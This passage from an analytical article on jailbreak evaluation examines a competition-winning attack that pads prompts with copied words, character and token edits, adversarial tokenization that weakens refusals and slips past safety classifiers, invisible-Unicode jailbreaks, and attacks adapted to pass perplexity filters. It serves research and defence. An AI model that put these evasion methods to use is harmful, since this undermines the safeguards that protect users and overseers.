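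One team did receive a total of 0.42 and thought it was an error. In the thread *Question about Track 1 Testing Phase Judging Model* (Roi, 2024), a member calculated that the team should have scored at least 0.47, with half the jailbreak score from keywords and a stealthiness of about 0.33. But the organisers announced later that day that the testing phase had not been using keywords, so the minimum of 0.47 didn't apply. The team also suspected that the scoring program had failed to read some of the judge's ratings, and may have been right.

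### The winning team's added words

*Transferable Ensemble Black-box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yang and Fu, 2024) describes the method that won the jailbreaking track. It ran two existing attacks, TAP and PAP, on every request and kept whichever result had the higher jailbreak score. PAP, which rewrites requests in persuasive language, was the competition's baseline.

The team then tried to raise the stealthiness score. It picked random words from the original request, left out the obviously harmful ones and inserted the rest into the adversarial prompt. It repeated this and selected the versions that were stealthier but kept their jailbreak score.

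The table gives the results for Gemma-2B, with totals recomputed from the competition's original formula.

| Method | Jailbreak score | Stealthiness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 0.8448 | 0.1742 | 0.7375 |
| PAP | 0.6957 | 0.2614 | 0.6262 |
| TAP and PAP combined | 0.8859 | 0.2064 | 0.7772 |
| Combined, with added words | 0.9325 | 0.4011 | 0.8475 |

PAP scored higher than TAP on stealthiness but much lower in total. It would have needed a stealthiness score of about 0.96 to match TAP's total.

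For the combined method without added words, Yang and Fu print totals of 0.7908 on Gemma-2B and 0.7701 on Gemma2-9B, but the formula gives 0.7772 and 0.7567. Weights of 0.86 and 0.14 would produce both printed totals, so Yang and Fu probably used the wrong weights for that row. The error understates the benefit of the added words, which raised the total on Gemma-2B by 0.070 rather than 0.057.

Of that gain, 0.039 came from the jailbreak score and 0.031 from stealthiness. Although stealthiness nearly doubled and the jailbreak score rose by only 5%, the jailbreak score contributed more because it has a larger weight. The results on Gemma2-9B were similar, with stealthiness rising from 0.1935 to 0.3896 and the jailbreak score from 0.8640 to 0.9133.

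### Whether the added words made the prompts stealthier

The competition's stealthiness score measures shared vocabulary. Yang and Fu say it reflects the difference in word frequency between the original request and the altered one, and they added words to keep what they call TF-IDF similarity high.

TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives each word in a text a weight, usually the number of times the word occurs in the text multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in a collection and n is the number that contain the word. Common words such as "the" therefore get little weight. The similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, and word order doesn't affect it.

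The documentation in Arize's *scikit learn* describes a similar score as a measure of token overlap, so synonyms and paraphrases look dissimilar. The baking request illustrates this. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table weights every word equally and ignores capitals and punctuation. The "loaf rewrite" is "What is the method for making a naturally leavened loaf in my own kitchen?"

| Altered request | Word edits | Word-overlap similarity |
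|---|---|---|
| Original words in reverse order | 8 | 1.00 |
| "bake" replaced with "buy" | 1 | 0.89 |
| Loaf rewrite | 14 | 0.00 |
| Loaf rewrite followed by "bread home bake sourdough" | 17 | 0.31 |

The loaf rewrite asks for the same thing as the original but has a word-overlap similarity of zero, while the request about buying bread scores 0.89. Adding four stray words from the original to the rewrite raises its similarity to 4/(√9 × √18), or 0.31, because the two texts now share four words and are 9 and 18 words long. It also increases the word-level edit distance from 14 to 17. A team would therefore gain points for the addition under a word-overlap score but lose points under a score based on edit distance.

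A human reader would probably find the version with stray words more suspicious than the loaf rewrite. The rewrite is an ordinary question, and adding "bread home bake sourdough" at the end makes it look as if something has gone wrong. Yang and Fu acknowledge that inserting words can damage a prompt's meaning.

Similarity to the original is an odd measure of stealth against an automatic filter, because a filter normally receives only the new prompt, not the original. One exception is a filter that compares prompts with a list of known harmful requests. If the original is on that list, a more similar prompt is easier to catch. Leaving out the most harmful words reduces this risk, but a prompt with no added words would have avoided it. Yang and Fu's results show that the prompts shared more words with the originals, but they report no tests of whether human readers or filters were less likely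 to notice them.

The competition's organisers kept the judge model secret to prevent "double jailbreaking", their term for a prompt manipulating the judge as well as the target (*Question about Track 1*, xxxcs, 2024). But they published how they calculated stealthiness, the competition's other score, and a team could raise it directly by copying words from the original prompt.

The higher jailbreak score is harder to explain. Yang and Fu believe that a model's defences respond to coherent harmful requests, and that scattered words disrupt the coherence. The rise could also come from how they selected prompts. They tried several random insertions and kept versions that maintained the jailbreak score, so the average was unlikely to fall and could rise by chance. Inserting the same number of unrelated harmless words, with the same number of tries, would help to separate these explanations.

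## Whether few edits preserve meaning and escape notice

Inserting "not" before "to bake" in the baking request takes four character edits, including the space, and one word edit. The result, "Tell me how not to bake sourdough bread at home", reverses the request. The rewrite about "a naturally leavened loaf" keeps the meaning but is at least 31 character edits away from the original. A prompt's meaning can therefore change after a few edits or survive many.

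It may still be true that texts with few edits usually keep their meaning and escape notice. Researchers have tested this by asking people to read altered texts. The main studies concern attacks on text classifiers, where an altered text counts as keeping its meaning if it still deserves its original label, such as "positive" for a film review.

### How often altered texts keep their label

For the AdvGLUE benchmark, Wang and colleagues filtered out around 90% of the examples their attacks generated, mostly with automatic filters. They report that these examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators, which overstates what the annotators found.

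An appendix gives the share of examples removed at each stage, averaged over five attacks that alter words. On film reviews, 62% of examples failed because they didn't also fool two other models, 16% because they changed more than 15% of the words, and 12% because annotators rejected them. Across all five tasks, annotators removed 10–14% of the generated examples.

Five people labelled each example, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four agreed and the majority chose the original label. This rule removed 53% of the film reviews they labelled and 58–71% of the examples for the other tasks, although every example had passed the 15% limit on changed words.

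Some of these rejections reflect ordinary disagreement, since annotators also make mistakes on unaltered texts. If annotators err independently and each is right with probability p, at least four of five are right with probability p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p). On unaltered film reviews, p was 0.892, so about 9% of those reviews would fail the same test. The table compares such estimates with the rejection rates for TextBugger, which makes typos, and TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms.

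| Task | Unaltered (estimate) | Typos | Near-synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the film review positive? | 9% | 22% | 63% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 25% | 35% | 78% |
| The same question on other texts (RTE) | 15% | 26% | 57% |
| Does the sentence answer the question? | 15% | 54% | 75% |
| Do the two questions mean the same? | 14% | 45% | 71% |

Typos did better than synonyms on every task, even though both had to meet the same limit on changed words. The rates are probably higher than for lightly edited texts in general, because an example had to fool several models to reach the annotators, and a change that alters the meaning is more likely to change every model's answer.

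Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 adults about nine attacks that replace words in film and service reviews of up to 50 words. They did not select the altered texts for transfer between models. Each participant first judged five altered and five unaltered texts, never seeing two versions of the same one. Participants correctly labelled 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals.

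Participants were right on 55.4% of the texts altered by BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to choose replacement words, and this was little better than guessing. They were right on 84–88% of the texts altered by TextFooler and three other attacks, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on the original texts.

Dyrmishi and colleagues included texts with up to 40% of their words changed and found no linear correlation between the number of changed words and whether people labeled a text correctly. This suggests that which words an attack replaces matters more than how many.

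People don't necessarily preserve meaning better than algorithms, even when they try to. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), 43 crowdworkers were asked to fool a classifier by replacing single words in film reviews while keeping the meaning and grammar intact. They saw the classifier's new prediction after each change. They succeeded on 48.8% of 170 reviews, but separate raters found that only 58% of the successful versions had kept their sentiment, compared with 82–93% for four automated attacks. The successful versions that kept their sentiment had only 4–8% of their words replaced on average, depending on the attack.

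BAE kept the sentiment in 82% of cases here, far more than in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. One likely reason is that these reviews had no 50-word limit. In one review, TextFooler replaced "dullest" with "neatest", which reverses the sentence's meaning, but raters still gave the review the most negative score, presumably because the rest was just as scathing. A nine-word request has no other sentences to preserve its meaning when a word is reversed.

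### Whether readers notice

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether a person had written each text or a computer had altered it. Participants suspected computer alteration in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. For the attack that raised the least suspicion, the rate was still 46.5%, more than twice the rate for originals.

Here, texts with more changed words seemed more suspicious and less clear. Participants suspected 25.5% of the altered texts they rated very clear and 86.8% of those they rated not clear. Mozes and colleagues found a similar but weak relationship, with a correlation of −0.31 between the share of words replaced and how natural a review seemed. This accounts for about a tenth of the variation in naturalness. A low word-modification rate is thus some evidence that a text will look natural to a reader, but not that it has kept its meaning.

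Participants found it harder to identify the altered words than to suspect that a text had been altered. In the texts they judged altered, they marked 45.28% of the words that an attack had changed. They could mark as many words as they liked, and wrong guesses didn't lower this figure. In a second task, they were told how many words had been changed and had to choose that many, and they found 52.38% of the changed words.

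These participants knew that a program might have altered what they were reading, so ordinary readers would probably be less suspicious. Alterations are also much rarer outside a study. If one text in a hundred were altered and readers reacted as they did in the survey, only about 3% of the texts they suspected would be altered. A moderator could therefore suspect most of the altered texts and still be unable to act on the suspicion.

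The survey's grammar results need more caution. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people were less likely to suspect texts in which they saw grammar errors, and that they saw fewer errors in texts with more changed words. An automatic checker found more errors in those texts. The questionnaire asked whether each text *respects* grammar rules, so a "yes" means no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, that mistake would explain both odd results.

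None of this measures how noticeable typos are. Dyrmishi and colleagues left out attacks that change individual characters because people spot them easily and spelling checkers can undo them. But people make typos all the time, so a reader can notice one without suspecting an attack. Someone who read "bake sourdugh bread" would probably notice the missing letter but not suspect anything.

### Edit distance beside embedding similarity

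A semantic-similarity score might capture what edit distance misses. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) report both measures for the same sentence pairs in *Prototype Transformer*. To test how steady a new type of language model would be, they built a set of 500 pairs for each of seven kinds of small change meant to preserve meaning. They measured similarity with MiniLM, a small embedding model that turns text into vectors, and edit distance in characters.

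| Kind of change | Average edit distance | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Word form (such as singular to plural) | 1.00 | 0.881 |
| Typo | 1.03 | 0.775 |
| Punctuation or capitals | 1.09 | 0.983 |
| Spelling variant ("color" to "colour") | 1.20 | 0.956 |
| Contraction ("cannot" to "can't") | 2.54 | 0.895 |
| Synonym | 5.89 | 0.828 |
| Abbreviation ("Doctor" to "Dr.") | 7.23 | 0.894 |

Edit distance and similarity are almost unrelated here. Typos and punctuation changes both take about one edit, but typos have the lowest similarity in the table and punctuation changes have the highest. Synonyms take nearly six times as many edits as typos and still score higher on similarity. Across the seven averages, the correlation between distance and similarity is about −0.2, and seven points are too few to distinguish that from zero.

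Each measure misranks some of these changes. Edit distance counts abbreviating "Doctor" to "Dr." as a much larger change than making a word plural, although "Doctor Smith" and "Dr. Smith" refer to the same person. The similarity score counts a typo as a larger change in meaning than a synonym, although a synonym can shift the sense and most readers will recognize a mistyped word. MiniLM was probably trained on few examples of each misspelling, so its vector for the sentence loses part of what the correct word contributed.

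The average similarities would probably be lower without the filtering, because Yordanov and colleagues removed pairs with a similarity of 0.75 or less and filled the gaps from hand-picked pools. The average for typos is barely above that cut-off, so many typo pairs must have only just passed. The paper also reports no human ratings of the pairs, so the table can't show which measure is closer to what readers think.

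### The case for counting edits

The best argument for edit distance concerns character edits, because people read misspelt words easily and a few wrong letters rarely change what a sentence asks for. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Brittlebench* by adding typos, split and merged words, and other changes to benchmark questions, without trying to cause any particular wrong answer. A language-model judge and three experts assessed samples of the changed questions. Overall, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed to reach the original answer.

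That figure is probably too high for the riskiest changes. The experts examined typos, split words, merged words and deleted common words, and agreed on about 89% of cases. They disagreed on the rest, which would be unlikely if nearly all of them had found nothing missing. Romanou and colleagues also kept typos out of equations, where one wrong symbol can change the answer.

Even so, the result fits the lower rejection rates for typos in AdvGLUE. The models handled the changes less well than the readers did. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most damaging change to words or spacing lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. An attacker using character edits needs this kind of gap between what people understand and what a model does.

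Random typos are a favourable test of whether small edits preserve meaning, however. An attacker keeps the edits that change the model's answer, and some of those work because they change the meaning. Substituting one letter can turn "home" into "hone", which is an obvious slip, but it can also turn "bake" into "take", which may read as intended. A random typo rarely produces another word that fits the sentence, but a search over thousands of edits can find one.

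Edit distance also doesn't need a model, so two researchers who agree on the unit and the text will always get the same number. A similarity score depends on the embedding model. Romanou and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is much larger than MiniLM, and found an average similarity of 0.962 between the original and changed questions, even though their default setting could put typos in half the words of a question. The typos that scored 0.775 with MiniLM affected one word each. The embedding model need not explain the whole gap, because the 0.962 also covers other kinds of change and the questions may be longer than the sentences in the MiniLM test. But a cut-off such as 0.8 clearly has no fixed meaning without the name of the model. The same applies to BERTScore, which PromptAttack uses as a filter.

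Similarity scores can also stay high when a small change reverses a request. If every word is weighted equally, the word-overlap similarity between the baking request and its "not" version is 9/√(9 × 10), or 0.95. Scores from an embedding model may also stay high, because averaging over a whole sentence can give too little weight to one decisive word.

Edit distance is therefore a sound measure of how much of the text changed. When the changes are a few typos, it is also a reasonable guide to whether people can still read the text, but it is a poor guide when an attack replaces, inserts or deletes whole words. No similarity score in these studies can substitute for a human check, though a score can help people choose which texts to check first.

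### Whether the answer serves the original request

The attacker wants an answer to the original request, so a jailbreak attack is valid only if the model's answer serves that request. The prompt has no label to preserve. Keeping its meaning helps, but is neither necessary nor sufficient.

A model can miss a small edit that changes a prompt's meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models 50 harmless programming problems and swapped pivotal words, such as "max" for "min". That swap takes two character edits and changes which program is correct. They ran the models' code on the tests for the original problem. Over up to ten successive swaps, the code still passed in 46% of cases, so the models had often solved the original problem instead of the altered one. The other 54% count as having adapted, but some of these were ordinary failures, since the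 models also failed 8–15% of the unaltered problems.

Deleting most of the text had less effect than swapping one word. Ismailov and Asanova report that the models' code still passed 85% of the time after they deleted 90% of the prompt, though their method section describes ten deletions of 10% of the *remaining* text, which would remove only about 65%. The models probably relied on what was left, especially the name of the function they had to write. When the researchers replaced this name with a neutral one, the pass rate fell to 65%. The models may also have been familiar with the problems, which came from a popular public website.

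Comparing the two prompts can therefore give the wrong verdict on an attack. The table applies this to the baking request.

| Request sent | Character edits | Answer received | Serves the original request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how to buy sourdough bread at home" | 3 | Shops that deliver | No |
| "Tell me how not to bake sourdough bread at home" | 4 | Common mistakes | Partly |
| "Tell me how not to bake sourdough bread at home" | 4 | A full recipe | Yes |
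| The loaf rewrite | At least 31 | A full recipe | Yes |

A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would accept all four answers. A judge that compares the answer with the altered prompt would accept the list of shops, because the list answers that prompt, and might reject the recipe in the third row. Only a judge that compares the answer with the original request, like the one in *SoK*, classifies all four correctly.

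The second row also shows that validity is a matter of degree. A beginner could learn something about the right method from a list of baking mistakes, but not enough to bake a loaf. The sentiment studies didn't allow for partial validity because they treated each review as either positive or negative, and those labels could miss lost detail. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants correctly labelled the sentiment of 86.8% of the texts altered by one attack. But when they saw altered and original texts side by side, they rated that attack only 2.09 out of 4 on average for preserving meaning. A request that lost that much detail might still be on the right topic but get a useless answer.

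Attacks that rewrite a prompt over many rounds are especially prone to request drift, the gradual loss of what the original asked for. Checking each version only against the one before doesn't prevent it. A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26° between two vectors. Three such steps in the same direction add up to about 78°. The similarity between the first and last versions is then 0.22, even though every step met a threshold of 0.9. Checking each version against the original request avoids this.

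Measuring drift helps explain why attacks fail, even when the judge already compares the answer with the original request. A success rate counts an attack as zero whether the model refused or answered a prompt whose meaning had changed, but these failures have different causes.

### Scoring similarity and harm together

The combined score in *The Art of the Jailbreak*, by Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026), uses two numbers between 0 and 1. S is the embedding similarity between the original request and the adversarial prompt, and H is the probability, according to a model, that the adversarial prompt is harmful. The formula is

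J(S, H) = [2S(1 − H) / (S + 1 − H)] × P_S × P_H.

The part in square brackets is the harmonic mean of S and 1 − H, which is high only if both are high. The other two parts are penalties that change smoothly between 0 and 1:

P_S = 1/(1 + e^(α(S − s_u))) and P_H = 1/(1 + e^(−β(H − h_ℓ))).

The penalty P_S lowers the score as S rises above a threshold s_u, where the prompt is nearly a copy. The penalty P_H lowers it as H falls below a threshold h_ℓ, where the prompt may no longer ask for anything harmful. The constants α and β set how steep each penalty is. With the constants that Hossain and colleagues chose, the score peaks at about S = 0.57 and H = 0.43.

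Without the second penalty, P_H, the formula would give its best scores to prompts that no longer contain the attacker's request. For example, a rewrite that has drifted into a harmless request on the same topic might have S = 0.90 and H = 0.02. Its harmonic mean would be 0.94, much higher than the 0.57 at the supposed optimum.

But P_H penalizes the worst and best outcomes for an attacker equally. A low H may mean that the harmful intent is gone, or that it is still there and the model that estimates H failed to detect it. A reader who has the original request could usually tell which, but H is computed from the new prompt alone.

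The location of the peak is also less informative than it looks, because it follows from the formula's shape and constants, not from a count of which prompts worked. It would mean something different with another embedding model, since similarity values vary so much between models. Hossain and colleagues report that the score separates weak, moderate and optimal prompts in a set of 114,000, but they used the score to sort prompts into those groups, so the separation isn't independent evidence.

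The score ignores the target model's answer, even though their definition of a successful jailbreak requires the model to give explicit or actionable information instead of refusing. They also list agreement between that answer and the original request among the things an evaluation should consider. The score could still be useful for sorting a large collection of prompts before anyone sends them to a model, provided that S and H are reported separately. J alone can't show whether a prompt scored badly because it nearly copied the request or because it drifted away from it.

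## What tokenizers and automatic filters register

A tokenizer turns text into tokens before a language model or an automatic filter processes it, while character edit distance counts changes to individual characters. Changing one letter may alter one token or several. Many filters rely on the probabilities that a model assigns to those tokens. A prompt can therefore change a great deal for a model or a filter even when its character edit distance is small or zero.

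### How one text can be split in several ways

Most current models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) explains that the vocabulary starts with single characters. The procedure finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the same joins in the order it learned them. The same text is therefore always split the same way, and this split is called the canonical tokenization, or standard split.

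The same text can also be split into tokens in other ways. Llama 3's tokenizer splits "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but its vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin". A text of n characters has n − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap can be a boundary or not, so there are at most 2^(n−1) splits. For the 43-character baking request, this limit is 2^42, or about 4.4 trillion. The true number is lower because the vocabulary lacks most long pieces, such as "w to ba".

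Two different ways of splitting the same text into tokens have a character distance of zero but a token distance above zero. Geh and colleagues count 1 for each inserted token and 0 for each deleted one, so their distance is the number of tokens in the new split that the standard split lacks. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, use "depth", the number of tokens in the new split minus the number in the standard one.

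| Standard split | New split | Levenshtein distance in tokens | Inserted tokens | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + enguin | peng + uin | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| token + ization | token + iza + tion | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Depth does not register the change to "penguin". The count of inserted tokens isn't a metric, because it depends on the direction of the change. For example, going from the three-token split of "tokenization" back to the standard split inserts only one token.

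### Unusual splits and refusals

Models can process unusual splits of text into tokens even though their training uses the standard split. Geh and colleagues gave three small open models 15 multiple-choice questions, with 128 random splits of each question at each distance from the standard one. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance increased.

Non-standard splits also weakened refusals. The researchers sampled splits of one harmful request and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates from 0 to 1 how fully an answer provides what was requested. The standard split tended to get the lowest score. On Llama 3, the score rose with distance from the standard split and then fell, perhaps because the model could no longer recover the request. On OLMo 2, it seemed to keep rising. Results from a single request are weak evidence for a general pattern.

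They then searched for the split of each request that made a compliant opening most likely. The table shows the average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench.

| Target model | Standard split | Searched split | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.023 | 0.275 | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.429 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.044 | 0.239 |

An attack with a character distance of zero scored higher than GCG on two of the three models. The same splits also helped requests get past safety classifiers, which are models trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard missed 3.27% of the requests in their standard split and 16.15% in the split found by search. ShieldGemma already missed 53.27% in the standard split and missed 63.27% in the searched one.

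Geh and colleagues attribute this to the narrower coverage of safety training, one of the explanations *Jailbroken* proposes for why unusual wording works. In general training, a model learns to recognise words split in many ways, but safety training teaches it to refuse requests split in the standard way.

Wolf and colleagues found signs of this when they trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity, the topic of a prompt and whether the model should refuse it. The searched splits made the refusal classifier less accurate but harmed the topic classifier no more than random splits of the same depth did. Adding the refusal signal back restored refusals.

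The number of changed tokens poorly predicts how much a model's output probabilities change. Wolf and colleagues tested all 526 ways to split a single token in two in 20 sentences and measured how each split changed the probability of a fixed continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less likely and the most damaging one made it about 56 times less likely, but 39.2% of splits made it more likely. When they made up to 20 splits per sentence, differences between sentences accounted for 43% of the variation in the effect. Ten extra tokens can therefore disturb one prompt much more than another.

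Training on varied token splits makes models less sensitive to how text is split. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), adversarial splits reduced a small Llama model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1% when it had been fine-tuned only on standard splits, but to 69.6% when it had been fine-tuned on varied ones. Making refusals similarly robust also requires training on harmful examples. When Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B to respond consistently to different splits of harmless prompts, the attack's success rate fell only from 40.0% to 31.5%.

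### Who controls the split

A person who runs an open-weight model can give it any sequence of tokens, but hosted services typically accept only text and tokenize it themselves, according to *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing models. The provider's tokenizer produces the standard split, which removes the attack. Geh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their search needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict.

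A service that accepts tokens could turn them back into text and tokenize it again. Geh and colleagues caution that this can lose information, because some vocabularies contain several tokens for the same text. Gemma 2, for example, has two for the letter "q". The model would still receive a standard split, but a user with a legitimate reason to choose one of the two tokens could no longer do so.

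How text is split into tokens also matters for attacks such as GCG, which search over tokens. The search can end on a sequence that the tokenizer would never produce from the same text, so the model receives different tokens when the attacker sends the text. Earlier tools tested the added string alone and missed tokens that form across its boundary with the request or the chat template. According to *AdversariaLLM*, correcting this and other tokenization errors raised attack success rates by up to 28% on some models, with the same attacks, model weights and requests. Two papers could report different success rates for the same attack because their software handles tokens differently.

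### What character edits do to tokens

Someone who can send only text can still change how a tokenizer splits it by changing characters. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured this effect in five tokenizer families at 10% noise. Word-level noise produced a token edit distance of 9–11% of the original length, while character-level noise produced 66–86%.

Word length explains part of the difference. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of containing at least one change. The tokenizer often has no single token for the misspelt word, so it splits the word into several pieces, which adds more token edits.

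Look-alike letters and invisible characters have an even greater effect. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* compared original and altered versions of 5,149 machine-written texts. The rates below are Levenshtein distance in tokens divided by the length of the longer version.

| Kind of change | Median token edit rate |
|---|---|
| Misspelt words | 0.012 |
| Changed capitals | 0.040 |
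| Synonyms | 0.183 |
| Paraphrase of the whole text | 0.613 |
| Look-alike letters | 0.963 |
| Invisible spaces between characters | 0.984 |

By this measure, a text that looks almost the same has changed more than one that a model has completely rewritten. The comparison covered at most 512 tokens of each text, and almost every text with invisible spaces was longer than that, so the full number of token edits was even larger.

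### Invisible and look-alike characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can store, includes characters with no visible shape of their own and letters from different alphabets that look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) points out that attackers can find both kinds in Unicode's own documentation.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models*, added 800 invisible characters (1,200 for one model) to harmful requests, which looked unchanged on screen. Tokenizers split most of these characters into three or four tokens each, so 800 become roughly 3,100 tokens.

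The attack, which adds optimised invisible characters to a request, succeeded on 80–100% of 50 AdvBench requests, depending on which of four older open models it targeted. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4, the judge, scored it 10 out of 10, and the evaluation allowed repeated attempts. Without added characters, the success rate was 12% on one model and zero on the others. With random invisible characters, it ranged from 0% to 28%. The random and optimised versions were about equally far from the original request, so the number of edits can't explain the difference in success.

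Such characters can also stop a model from understanding a text. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model lost 72% of its correct answers when an invisible space followed every character, and 57% when Cyrillic look-alikes replaced every letter that had one. Across 16 kinds of change, the loss closely followed the growth in the number of tokens (rank correlation 0.96). The model lost only 16% of its correct answers when 300 ordinary words were added after the text, although that change takes well over a thousand character edits.

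Accents and extra-wide letters are visible on most screens, although the paper states that a reader can't see any of the character changes it tests. The claim is true of the invisible spaces.

### Normalising text before measuring

Researchers can remove many of these differences before computing a distance. The most common Unicode procedure for this, NFKC, replaces special forms of a character with the ordinary one, such as a full-width "ｂ" with "b". It doesn't remove invisible spaces or turn Cyrillic letters into Latin ones, so these need separate steps. The table shows how the character distance from the baking request changes with each added step.

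| Altered request | Stored text | After NFKC | Invisible characters also removed | Look-alikes also replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Invisible space after every character | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyrillic "a", "e" and "o" | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Four misspelt words | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The misspellings rank last when distance is measured on the stored text, but first when it is measured after all three normalisation steps. If a paper reports a distance without describing its normalisation, readers cannot tell which version of the text was measured.

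Speech-recognition researchers face a similar problem when they compare transcripts. *OpenWER* (2026) recommends normalising both texts before aligning them by Levenshtein distance, so that meaningless differences don't inflate the error rate. It also notes that the order of the steps matters. For prompts, a program that corrects spelling should remove invisible characters first, because a word containing one won't match any dictionary entry.

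The distance between stored texts better describes what the model's tokenizer receives, while the distance after normalisation better describes what a reader sees. The attack by Gao and colleagues produces one of the largest distances before normalisation and a distance of zero after it, so a paper on such attacks should report both.

A service can also use normalisation as a defence, removing invisible characters before the prompt reaches the model so that only the plainly worded request remains. But removing or replacing characters everywhere would damage legitimate text. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, many emoji depend on them, and replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would garble Russian.

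### A common budget based on perplexity

Perplexity is the obvious alternative if edit distance is a poor predictor of what an automatic filter will catch. Boreiko and colleagues propose a common perplexity limit for all jailbreaks, to make them as comparable as attacks on images became under an agreed limit. An edit limit would not work for this because it would exclude AutoDAN for its length alone. A perplexity limit applies to the finished prompt, however the attacker produced it.

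They don't use a language model to compute perplexity, since the result would depend on the model and an attacker could exploit the model's own weaknesses. They count how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a collection of a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability of token w after token v is

P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v),

where C(v, w) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(v) is the number of times v occurs. Adding 1 to the count of each pair keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. This is called a bigram model, the simplest N-gram model that takes context into account. Anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt score badly.

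The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven adjacent pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/P over them. The prompt fails if any window's perplexity reaches 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of natural text through.

This threshold is lenient. Suppose ordinary pairs have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and rare ones 1 in 10 million. A window with two rare pairs has a perplexity of about 14,000 and passes, while one with three has a perplexity of about 52,000 and fails. The filter is therefore unlikely to block a prompt for a single odd word but will probably block one that contains a run of random symbols.

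The filter stopped nearly all prompts from GCG and PRS (also called the Simple Adaptive Attack). Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to consider only prompts that would pass the filter. The table shows average success rates over ten models and 300 HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Original, no filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
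| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

PRS and GCG lost only a few points and still did better than the three attacks designed to produce fluent text. Testing only the original versions would have made it look as if the filter had almost eliminated the two strongest attacks.

A stricter threshold helps more, but it also makes a service reject more ordinary text. With the filter set to reject 5% of natural text, PRS barely exceeded 25% on Llama 2 7B, if at all.

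Boreiko and colleagues also tested a filter based on the target model's own perplexity. PRS reached a 62% success rate against both filters on 50 requests, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the model-based one. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such filters can appear stronger than they are, because researchers run out of computing time before the attack succeeds.

The threshold also works badly in some languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English requests but 68.7% of their Finnish translations and 37.7% of the French ones. Boreiko and colleagues link the high rates to languages with many word forms, but that doesn't explain why the filter rejected only 1.0% of the Russian requests and none of the Korean ones. The Llama 2 tokenizer may break those scripts into very small pieces, and pairs of small pieces tend to be common.

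Small pieces can make altered text look predictable too. One detector in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* labels a text as machine-written if its perplexity is low, meaning that its tokens are probable on average. It flagged 61% of the unaltered machine-written texts, 91% of those with look-alike letters and 100% of those with invisible spaces. The altered texts therefore tended to have lower perplexity than the originals, although nearly all their tokens had changed.

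The likely reason is repetition. Once a model has seen the same invisible character after each of several letters, it can predict the next one almost perfectly. If each letter has a perplexity of 20 and three nearly certain tokens follow it, the average perplexity is 20^(1/4), or about 2.1. This may not apply to the characters that Gao and colleagues added, which follow no regular pattern.

### An audit with no detections

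In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an August 2026 audit, a perplexity filter missed all 346 successful jailbreaks among 3,000 records. The audit's prompts were fluent role-plays, hypothetical scenarios and similar texts from more than 40 public sources, and nobody had optimised them to pass such a filter.

The 3,000 records come from only 100 prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds. The filter detected none of the 100 prompts, but its true detection rate on such prompts could still be as high as about 3%. The result also depends partly on how the audit selected its prompts. It defines a "semantic" jailbreak as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, which a filter for unusually high perplexity can't be expected to catch.

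The filter's designers had warned that it would miss prompts written by people. They built it for strings like those GCG generates, nearly 90% of which had a perplexity above 1,000 in their tests. The audit shows that this limitation matters in practice, since an attacker can copy a working prompt from a public website and get it past the filter without knowing the filter exists.

### Few edits and low perplexity

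Four versions of the baking request show that edit distance can be low when perplexity is high, and high when perplexity is low. The perplexity labels are those expected from a typical English language model.

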